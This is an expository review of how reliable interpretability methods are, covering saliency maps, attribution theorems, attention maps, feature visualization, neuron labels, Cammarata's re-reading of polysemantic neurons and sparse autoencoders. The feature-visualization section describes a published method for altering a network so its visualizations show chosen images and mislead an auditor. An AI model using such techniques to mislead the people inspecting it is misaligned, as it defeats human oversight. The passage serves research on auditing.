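Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the scoring. A common measure of how much a map has changed is SSIM, which scores how visually similar two images are. Pure noise does extremely well on this test because one sample doesn't resemble the next, and plain gradients are noisy. The choice of score also matters in the original results. On SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps for one large network stayed about as close to the original maps as those of the two methods that failed.

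Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map shouldn't change completely after randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no change to the layers above can make the output depend on it, so the map should leave the lake blank both before and after. They found that Guided Backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, was better than the plain gradient at predicting which parts of an image would affect the output if blurred. Both critiques are objections to using the test to rank or discard methods, not to the requirement that a map depend on the model.

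Recent papers give the test a more modest role. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats it as necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only as a complementary diagnostic because of its known shortcomings. *REPEAT* (2024) and *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) use a revised version, which subtracts the complexity of the trained network's maps from that of a random network's maps and divides the result by the trained network's figure. If the complexity is 5 for the random network and 4 for the trained one, the score is 0.25. A method that produced equally noisy maps for both networks would score about 0, so noise alone no longer produces a good score.

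Some papers still infer too much from passing a randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a network designed to be easier to interpret. The network's heat maps change a great deal when its weights are randomised, and the paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

### Inferring behaviour from a map

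Small changes to the image can also alter a map. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for changes that a person wouldn't notice and that altered the map as much as possible while keeping the predicted label the same. One version of the search shifted the map's centre of mass, and another drew the highlighting towards a chosen region. They tested these changes on 512 correctly classified photographs with three heat-map methods, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. In their examples, the highlighting jumped to parts of the image that a person would consider irrelevant.

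This happens partly because the network's score behaves roughly like a surface made of many flat pieces, and the gradient changes abruptly where two pieces meet. A tiny change to the image that crosses one of these boundaries can change the gradient completely while hardly affecting the score. Plain gradient maps from before and after the attack are therefore both correct, but it is a mistake to read either as a description of how the network treats similar images.

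Integrated Gradients and SHAP, another popular method, seem less dependent on a single point. The values they assign to an input's features add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output on the baseline. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the value assigned to each feature depends only on that feature's function. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that methods with these two properties can fail to do better than guessing at predicting what happens when a feature changes.

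The proof is simple for a model f with one feature. The value at an input x must be f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. Changing f far from x, where part of the baseline lies, can make this value any number without affecting whether f is rising or falling near x. A rising model and a falling model can therefore receive identical values. For instance, a loan model might give an applicant a score of 1 and a baseline applicant with no income a score of 0. Income gets a value of 1 whether the score is still rising at the applicant's income or has already peaked and begun to fall. With more features, the same argument works for a model that uses only one of them.

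The value alone is therefore not enough to tell the two cases apart reliably. A rule guaranteed to recognise rising models 80% of the time can't be guaranteed to recognise falling ones more than 20% of the time, and a biased coin does equally well. This result doesn't apply to the plain gradient for small enough changes, because the gradient depends only on the model's behaviour at the input.

The theorem covers every model that a flexible network could represent, but training might produce only well-behaved ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They trained ten on each of their datasets and used the maps to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did better on tabular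 data, but on images every method was close to chance. The image test treated single pixels as features, whereas people read heat maps by region, so larger patches might be more informative. To test whether a network relies on a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend altering the watermark many times and recording the output.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some of the ways the model could behave on other inputs. Günther and colleagues proved that a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but becomes informative if the user also knows that the output never changes too steeply or curves too sharply. Likewise, SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. A practical fix would be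 to publish evidence of a model's smoothness along with the explanation. The proofs concern tabular data, and the paper leaves image classifiers to future work.

If two correlated features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) includes a proof, verified in the proof-checking software Lean, that no complete ranking of such features can be both faithful and stable. If the ranking changes after a model is retrained, an auditor can't assume the explanation method has malfunctioned.

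### Using heat maps to find faults

One argument for heat maps is that they expose spurious cues, features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. In a well-known demonstration, an explanation revealed that a network was identifying wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether this works when nobody knows which cue to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a network as defective if adding the cue to images it had assigned to other classes made it reassign more than 85% of them to the class associated with the cue.

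When an image contained the tag, the maps usually highlighted it, but they also tended to highlight it for sound networks that didn't use it. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the sound networks' maps scored between 0.41 and 0.81 against a map that marked only the tag. None of the methods reliably exposed the blurred background.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings for the defective classifier:

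| What participants saw | Not warned about spurious cues | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

The heat maps did make people more cautious, and participants who saw them gave the sound classifier a median rating of 4. But a rating of 3 is hardly a rejection, and the median fell to 2 only with scores for named concepts, which require somebody to name the cue in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used a different measure and reached a more hopeful conclusion about some methods, although a good score doesn't guarantee that a person will notice the cue.

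In medicine, people often judge a map by whether it points to the disease. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist who didn't know which method had produced each map examined 150 Grad-CAM maps from a standard network for 3D scans. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed accurately to the lesion's core. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) found that Grad-CAM fell furthest short of human performance on small abnormalities with complex shapes. Larger models don't consistently fix this, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026).

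A map that localises a lesion poorly may still be faithful, because the network may have relied on something else in the image. A more direct test is to delete patches of the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and track how quickly the network's confidence falls. The area under the resulting curve should be small if the map is faithful.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, showed how much this test depends on the way patches are deleted. They compared several kinds of map for a breast-MRI classifier. When they deleted patches by painting them black, every kind of map scored about 0.35, and so did deleting patches in random order. When they instead stopped the network from using the patches, random order scored 0.51 and the best maps 0.34. Black patches probably look so unlike a normal scan that they disrupt the network wherever they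 fall. Most of the maps highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, yet their scores differed widely, so how plausible a map looked was a poor guide to its score. The classifier was only 57% accurate, and the ranking of methods might not hold for a better one.

### The dispute over attention maps

In many language models, attention weights determine how much information each position takes from the others. Because the network itself uses these weights, drawing them as a heat map over the words seems to make a separate explanation method unnecessary.

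Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They studied older text classifiers, recurrent networks with an attention layer on top. The attention weights often agreed only weakly with gradient-based measures of which words mattered. For many texts, Jain and Wallace also found a very different set of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, so the original heat map was only one of several compatible with the same answer.

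Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, whereas a network has to generate the weights for all texts with one learned rule. They sometimes succeeded in training entire networks to reproduce the original predictions with different attention weights. But when they transferred both sets of weights to a simpler classifier, the altered weights were less useful than the original ones, which suggests that the original weights had captured something real about the words. They also found datasets on which making all the weights equal hardly reduced accuracy, so attention can't explain much about the predictions on those datasets, whatever its heat map looks like.

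The disagreement was partly over the meaning of "explanation". Jain and Wallace looked for weights that the prediction depended on, while Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention could provide a plausible explanation without being the only one.

By the later layers of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, each position already contains information from many others, so a large attention weight on a position isn't necessarily a large weight on the word that started there. A technique called attention rollout combines the weights of successive layers to trace the information back, but only approximately.

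Poolpol and colleagues included two attention maps in their breast-MRI study, one from the last layer and one from rollout. Both scored about 0.41 in the deletion test, clearly better than random order (0.51) but worse than the best gradient-based maps (0.34). Much of that gap arose because the gradient-based maps were specific to one diagnosis. When the researchers averaged them over all diagnoses, their scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.48. In this classifier, the attention maps gave some indication of which patches mattered, but not of which diagnosis they supported.

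### Images optimised to excite a unit

Feature visualization uses the gradient to change the image. A program starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel affects the chosen unit's activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase that activation, and repeats. Most programs also penalise unnatural images. For the two-pixel classifier, maximising 3x₁ − 2x₂ with a penalty of x₁² + x₂² gives the image (1.5, −1). Neither value is possible if brightness runs from 0 to 1, so the program needs further restrictions, which affect how the finished picture looks.

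Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that their visualizations displayed whatever the researchers wanted. They began with Inception-V1, an object-recognition network whose neurons other researchers have since reinterpreted. Suppose one of its units, F, responds to feathers, and another, D, responds to doughnuts. The researchers trained an extra classifier, E, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and added a unit A that in effect computes:

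A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

Here k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During visualization, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The program therefore draws a doughnut for a unit that responds only to feathers in photographs. The researchers could replace the doughnut with any pattern, including the Mona Lisa. When they altered every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

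Their second method, which needed no classifier, exploited the fact that synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added components that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. The synthetic images for all 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, then looked nearly the same, while the network's accuracy did not change.

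A dishonest developer could use such tricks against an auditor, but the tricks don't show that visualizations of ordinary networks are misleading. Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested how an unaltered Inception-V1 processes synthetic images. If a synthetic cat activates the "cat" unit for the same reasons as a photograph of a cat, the two should also activate similar units in earlier layers. The researchers measured this similarity on a scale where photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Synthetic images scored about 0 against photographs of their own class through the first two-thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

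The researchers accept that synthetic images may differ from photographs in fine detail, but a network is thought to detect parts of objects by its middle layers, and a difference there is harder to dismiss. Still, they tested only the class units in the last layer of one network. Interpretability researchers often use feature visualization for hidden units, which don't have labels, so this comparison would be harder to make.

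They also proved limits on what anyone can learn from the inputs that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations. For example, two units could each have an activation that goes from 0 to 1, without ever falling, as a single input goes from 0 to 1. The first stays close to 0 until the input has almost reached 1, while the second jumps close to 1 at the start. Their visualizations are identical, but at an input of 0.5 the first is almost off and the second almost fully on. Even for functions that never decrease, no prediction based on the extremes can be guaranteed to do better than guessing the midpoint. Guarantees are possible only under strong assumptions, such as the function being a straight line with one input.

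Experiments with people suggest that synthetic images are useful even without a guarantee. In 2021, Judy Borowski and colleagues gave participants synthetic images for a unit and asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Participants were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but their accuracy rose to 92% when they were given photographs from a dataset instead. The same year, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues asked participants to predict how covering part of a photograph would change a unit's activation. Synthetic images again had no substantial advantage over natural ones.

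Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to explore a network, but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and advise combining them with dataset examples. They add that someone with access to the network can manipulate those examples too.

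## Selected examples and the cat-and-car neuron

Photographs and sentences from a dataset avoid the oddities of synthetic images because they are the kind of input the network normally processes. But a unit may respond to millions of them, and a figure has room for perhaps twenty. The conclusions a reader can draw depend on how those twenty were chosen.

Cherry-picking means choosing examples because they support a claim. A researcher who looks through a hundred neurons and publishes the three with the tidiest panels has cherry-picked the neurons. A program usually picks the examples within each panel, sorting the inputs by how strongly the neuron fired and printing the top of the list. Anyone with the same data would get the same panel, so the researcher's hopes can't influence it. But the panel is still a selection, and the inputs in it may look nothing like the others that make the neuron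 fire.

### What a top twenty leaves out

Suppose a neuron fires on 10,000 tokens in a dataset, and a researcher labels it "legal language". Only 3,000 of the tokens (30%) are legal language, but they include the 1,000 on which the neuron fires most strongly, so the top 20 all fit the label. A random 20 would contain about six legal tokens, and the chance that all 20 would fit is 0.3²⁰, or about one in 29 billion. If all 20 tokens in a random sample did fit, that would be overwhelming evidence that the label fits more than 30% of the tokens. The top 20 are no evidence of this, because they all fit even when the label is right for only 30%.

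A label's precision is the share of the neuron's firings that fit the label, here 30%. Its recall is the share of all fitting inputs on which the neuron fires. If the dataset contains 60,000 legal tokens and the neuron fires on 3,000 of them, recall is 5%. Even a random panel of the neuron's firings can't show this, because it excludes the 57,000 legal tokens on which the neuron doesn't fire. Estimating recall requires a separate sample of legal text.

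Ranking examples by activation is reasonable because a neuron's strongest firings may account for most of its effect. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had most of their influence on later layers through the highest 3% and lowest 3% of their activations. But for a neuron that processes a billion tokens, the highest 3% is 30 million tokens, and a panel of 20 examples shows fewer than one in a million of those. Sampling from several bands of activation, from the strongest to the weakest, would show how far below the strongest activations the label still fits.

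### Labels that change with the dataset

The choice of dataset also affects the panel. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early language model from Google. They took a single neuron and collected the sentences that activated it most strongly in each of several datasets. The top sentences from each dataset had an obvious theme, but the theme changed from one dataset to the next. Somebody with only one dataset would have named the neuron with confidence, but the name would have depended on which dataset they used.

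Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of English. To see how a narrow dataset can produce the illusion, suppose a neuron's activation rises with both the formality of a sentence and the number of names in it. In an encyclopaedia, nearly every sentence is formal, so the top-ranked sentences are the ones with many names. In a set of novels where most sentences mention a character, the top-ranked sentences come from formal letters. Both panels of examples are accurate, but a label based on either one would miss half of what the neuron responds to.

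Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed testing every label on several datasets as a remedy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) list unstable labels among the observations that turned researchers away from single neurons.

Another was the poor quality of automated descriptions. In 2023 a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, from text excerpts marked with each neuron's activations. GPT-4 then tried to predict the activations from the description alone, and the team scored each description by how closely the predictions matched the real activations. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

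Even the best scores were unreliable. Later in 2023, Jing Huang, Christopher Potts and colleagues tested whether neurons fired on all the text that matched their descriptions (recall) and only on that text (precision). The most confident descriptions still had high error rates. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the descriptions implied.

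### Cats, cars and dogs in one image model

The best-known example panel in interpretability comes from *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Cammarata and four colleagues. They studied InceptionV1, the image network that Geirhos and colleagues later used for their doughnut experiment. Most of their results were encouraging. They could follow how the network built a circle detector from curves, or a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. But some neurons, which they called polysemantic, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The famous one, unit 55 in layer 4e, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

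Their explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. For instance, four neurons can store six concepts if each concept activates a different pair. A unit in the next layer can detect the concept stored in neurons 1 and 2 by adding their activations and firing when the total exceeds 1.5. If each active neuron has an activation of 1, the total is 2 when that concept is present, 1 when a concept sharing one of the two neurons is present, and 0 otherwise.

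The scheme fails when two concepts occur together. If one uses neurons 1 and 2 and the other uses 3 and 4, all four neurons are on and all six detectors fire. Superposition therefore works best for things that rarely appear together, such as cat faces and car fronts. Each neuron takes part in three concepts that may be unrelated, so its example panel could show three different subjects and give little idea of what the network was doing.

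*Zoom In* also presented a circuit that seemed to show superposition happening. A car feature in one layer appeared to spread over a set of dog neurons in the next, as though the network were storing the car feature there for later layers to retrieve. Both examples became well known outside the field. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* used the cat-and-car neuron to explain to general readers why researchers needed a theory of superposition. Many researchers stopped studying neurons directly and instead trained sparse autoencoders to separate the overlapping concepts.

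### Cammarata's re-reading

In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, wrote that he and his co-authors had misread both examples. The car-and-dog circuit was the only one of its kind they had shown, and the only one he ever saw. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second.

Leiphone (雷峰网, 2026), a Chinese technology news site, reports that in the new reading, unit 4e:55 detects V shapes. Foxes' pointed faces, jets of flame, the noses of cars and the spray from fireboats all activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it. Cammarata blames the original mistake partly on feature visualization. The network's training images contained so many cats and dogs that the visualization program tended to add whiskers and fur to whatever it drew. His team made the program stay closer to how real photographs activate the unit, and also looked at what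 suppresses it.

On this account, the "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. The car signal passes through them and continues to the circuits for cars and for dogs. This removes the main evidence for a hidden store. In the four-neuron scheme, a later unit has to add neurons 1 and 2 to recover the concept stored there. Cammarata says no later neuron combines the dog neurons in this way.

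He proposes that most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then learns to detect offshoots of it during training. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Leiphone describes a longer chain in which a neuron for rapeseed flowers comes to respond to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli.

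A chain of this kind is easy to invent afterwards. A resourceful person could probably link any two photographs in four or five steps, so a plausible story about flowers and broccoli is weak evidence on its own. The order of events during training is better evidence. If saved copies of the model show that the neuron fired on "iy" first, "diy" later and the full phrase last, the chain describes something that happened. It would also help to give people randomly paired concepts and count how often they find an equally convincing path.

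Cammarata's retraining experiments are stronger evidence than either of his re-read examples, because they test a prediction of superposition. If neurons become polysemantic when a network has too few of them for its features, a network of the same size trained on the same images should have the same problem. Cammarata kept the size and images the same and added improvements that designers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer of the improved version easily interpretable, a difference that a shortage of neurons can't explain.

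He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for different kinds, but he did not find neurons that combined unrelated things. Leiphone reports a harsher test in which he retrained InceptionV1 with one early layer cut from 480 neurons to 10. All ten remained readable. One detected curves and rings, merging ten earlier detectors for different angles, and two detected round shapes.

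The harsher test is less demanding than it looks from the numbers, because curves at different angles are versions of the same thing and merge naturally. A deep layer would be a better place to look for arbitrary combinations, since it deals with things like fire engines and spaniels, which don't merge naturally. The range of sizes partly addresses this problem, but only for the improved design. When Cammarata retrained the original design, its deep layers were still messy. He followed the least legible neurons he could find and saw them growing into neighbouring territory, which he takes as a sign that they were never tangled.

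Two other findings are harder to fit into his account. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the same network. It identified curve detectors that nobody had found among the single neurons, and it split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. If the network contains those detectors, it spreads them over several neurons. According to Leiphone, Cammarata replied that sparse autoencoder features respond several times more broadly than the original neurons, which raises the possibility that the tool created them.

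The other finding comes from language models. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows two neurons side by side, one that responds to French text and one that responds to six unrelated sequences of words. The second looks clearly polysemantic, and this evidence doesn't depend on the errors in *Zoom In*, but the panel shows only what makes the neuron fire. Cammarata describes a "Titanic" neuron that seemed to have several unrelated jobs but was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The software had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. The six sequences may or may not have a common consequence too.

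### How the 90% estimate depends on its threshold

Cammarata's essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", since each can have its own meaning. Its most quoted number comes from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, in which he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

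Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how far down the audit goes into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Two auditors could both measure the legal-language neuron correctly and still get different results. One who looked only at its 1,000 strongest firings would find that they all fit the label and record one job, while one who looked at all 10,000 would find that 70% of them don't fit.

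Cammarata argues that weak activations are mostly responses to related material. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons had no arbitrary mixtures among their strong activations, though he notes that the samples were small. He also doubts that a single score matters much. He had removed the number but restored it because early reviewers felt lost without one.

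This 90% and the 1.7% from 2023 come from different models, tools and definitions of success, so the gap between them does not show that neurons have become fifty times more readable.

### Tests on whole language models

In November 2026 Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a technical paper with more systematic evidence. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, while the other groups stay idle. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass, the model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

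The researchers then traced which earlier components made each neuron fire and which later components used its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers deliberately studied this rather than whether the texts that make a neuron fire look alike, because what counts as one concept is partly a matter of choice. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, which readers could easily miss given the essay's title, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

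AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested these in several ways. In one test, a judge model that saw only a description could tell passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is much better than would have been expected from the 2023 descriptions, but random text is an easy comparison. A neuron described as responding to Colorado also needs to be tested on text about similar places, such as Wyoming and Utah.

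High accuracy can also go with low precision, for the same reason that a monitor for rare dangerous prompts raises mostly false alarms. If a neuron fires in 1% of passages, and the judge is wrong on 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't, the neuron will fire in only 16% of the passages the judge picks.

In another test, the judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers put those predictions into the model in place of the real activations. Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and the simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage, though this figure applies only where the neuron fires strongly. Agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what activates a neuron most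 strongly, but Geirhos and colleagues proved that behaviour at the extremes doesn't determine behaviour in between.

Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied what neurons contribute to the output. Each time a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the information passing through the model. If the neuron took part in several unrelated concepts, as in the four-neuron scheme, its vector would push towards all of them whenever it fired. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They read the vectors with a tool called the J-lens, so their count could miss concepts that the tool can't detect.

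One of their examples shows how an input panel can mislead in the other direction, by making a neuron look less coherent than it is. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about who wrote the Gospels. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. Although the neuron has one clear effect, anyone who used it to detect password cracking would also get false alarms from questions about the Gospels.

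Goodfire's sparsity figure came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token if its loss was to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. In the four families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

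| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Growth in model size | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

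In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. This supports the claim that most of a model's neurons hardly matter on any given token. But reading the neurons that do matter, at one per second, would take a person more than three days for a single token of the largest Gemma model. AI agents can work much faster, though a person still has to trust their summary.

The same study qualifies Goodfire's headline figure. Tigges and colleagues did not prune one expert, which is active on every token. Counting that expert raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%, although ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens that reached them. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model and gives a reason the result might differ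 there.

The title *LLMs are not already clean* also claims more than the study shows. A model could require 286,000 neurons per token even if each neuron had one clear job. inneratom-ai has announced a separate study of Cammarata's 90% estimate, which would test that claim directly.

### Judging the correction by its own standard

Cammarata's re-reading is consistent with the observations in *Zoom In*. Unit 4e:55 does respond to cat faces and car fronts, as a V-shape detector would. He disputes the inference that those inputs are unrelated and that the network packed them together for lack of space. In the terms used earlier, this is both a reanalysis and a correction by one of the paper's six authors. He describes his essay as informal and as a working hypothesis.

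The new label needs the tests that the old one lacked. A random sample of the images that excite 4e:55 would show what share contain a V, and a random sample of images with a V would show what share excite it. The label also has to account for the cat legs in the original description. Foxes and fireboats are vivid examples, but they were chosen, just as the cats and cars were. The same is true of the Trump and Titanic neurons.

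Cammarata's claim about the dog neurons needs a different kind of support because it is a claim that something is absent. Leiphone reports that his team used AI agents to trace the circuit and cut its connections, which is stronger evidence than a panel of images. But showing that no later neuron takes a combination as input requires searching everywhere such a neuron might be and reporting how thorough the search was. Barez and colleagues ask the same of audit teams that find no circuit for deception.

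The correction is clearly better supported than the original in some respects. Retraining a network with the suspected cause removed is a real experiment, and the companion paper tests its descriptions on what they predict and includes random directions as a baseline. Cammarata has also published a viewer for the improved network, where readers can look up neurons he didn't select, which they can't do with a printed panel. An attractive viewer can still give readers a false sense of having checked, particularly if it displays the top-ranked examples. "Easily interpretable" is also a judgement, so the 99% to 100% figure would be more convincing if it came from raters who didn't know which network they were looking at.

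The choice of text also matters, as it did for BERT. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work and graphics but asks which prompts and documents produced the results. The post lists kinds of text that would make a harder test, including gibberish, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and jailbreaks. Safety claims are mostly about unusual inputs like these, and a neuron's label may not be accurate for them.

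Other researchers doubted that the finding changes much, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Christopher Potts of Stanford University, who had helped test the 2023 descriptions, said the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and said the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

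Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they describe different things. Cammarata is estimating the share of neurons with a main function that somebody can name. Hilton is talking about the workings of the whole model, which include how hundreds of thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

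Nanda's response fits a position he had already taken. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and seven colleagues explained why their team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and toward working directly on safety problems and judging progress by measured results. By that standard, readable neurons are worth having if they help detect or change something that matters. Shone and Dunlap (2026) have begun to test this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They found that single neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

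## Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Each feature is a combination of neurons, which should be easier to interpret than a single neuron if the network uses superposition. Researchers present SAE features in the same kind of example panel as neurons, but the feature panels usually look tidier.

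### Encoder, decoder and loss

In the four-neuron scheme described earlier, each of six concepts switches on a different pair of neurons. An ideal SAE for this scheme has six features, one for each concept. Its encoder calculates how active each feature is. For the concept stored in neurons 1 and 2, it can add the two activations, subtract 1, multiply by 1.41 and replace any negative result with zero. This gives 1.41 for the vector (1, 1, 0, 0) and zero when any one of the other five concepts is active alone.

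The decoder gives each feature a fixed direction of length 1, here (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). It multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds the results, which here restores (1, 1, 0, 0).

Training adjusts both parts to make the following loss as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x is the original vector, x̂ is the reconstruction, fᵢ is the activation of feature i, and λ is a number the researchers choose. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises feature activations. In the example, the error is zero and the penalty is 1.41λ. A dictionary made of the four neurons would also reconstruct the vector perfectly, but it would need two activations of 1, giving a penalty of 2λ. Training therefore favours the feature that stands for the concept.

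The same arithmetic can also lead the SAE to learn features that don't match the network's concepts. When two concepts occur together and all four neurons are on, the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) splits equally well into neurons 1 and 2 plus 3 and 4, 1 and 3 plus 2 and 4, or 1 and 4 plus 2 and 3. Each split has a penalty of 2.83λ. A seventh feature with direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) would reduce the penalty to 2λ. If the combination is common, giving it a separate feature lowers the SAE's loss whether or not the network treats it as one concept, because the loss doesn't depend on what later layers do with the activations.

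The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate activations. If a feature's true strength is s, the value a that minimises (s − a)² + λa is s − λ/2. Newer designs avoid this. TopK, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active features for each token.

Researchers usually label features much as OpenAI's team described neurons in 2023. A language model writes a label, which is then scored by how accurately a model can use it to predict where else the feature fires. This method can produce more labels than most people will check by hand. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimates that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

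### The first features and the Golden Gate Bridge

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) popularised the method in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors and focused on one with 4,096 features. Many of these features responded to a recognisable subject, such as DNA sequences or legal language, and had no matching neuron.

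The researchers offered their most detailed cases as an existence proof. They took no position on whether the network was really made of features or features were just a convenient description, though similar features in different models suggested to them that features were more than that. They also looked for a metric for whether an SAE was working, and reported that they hadn't found a satisfactory one.

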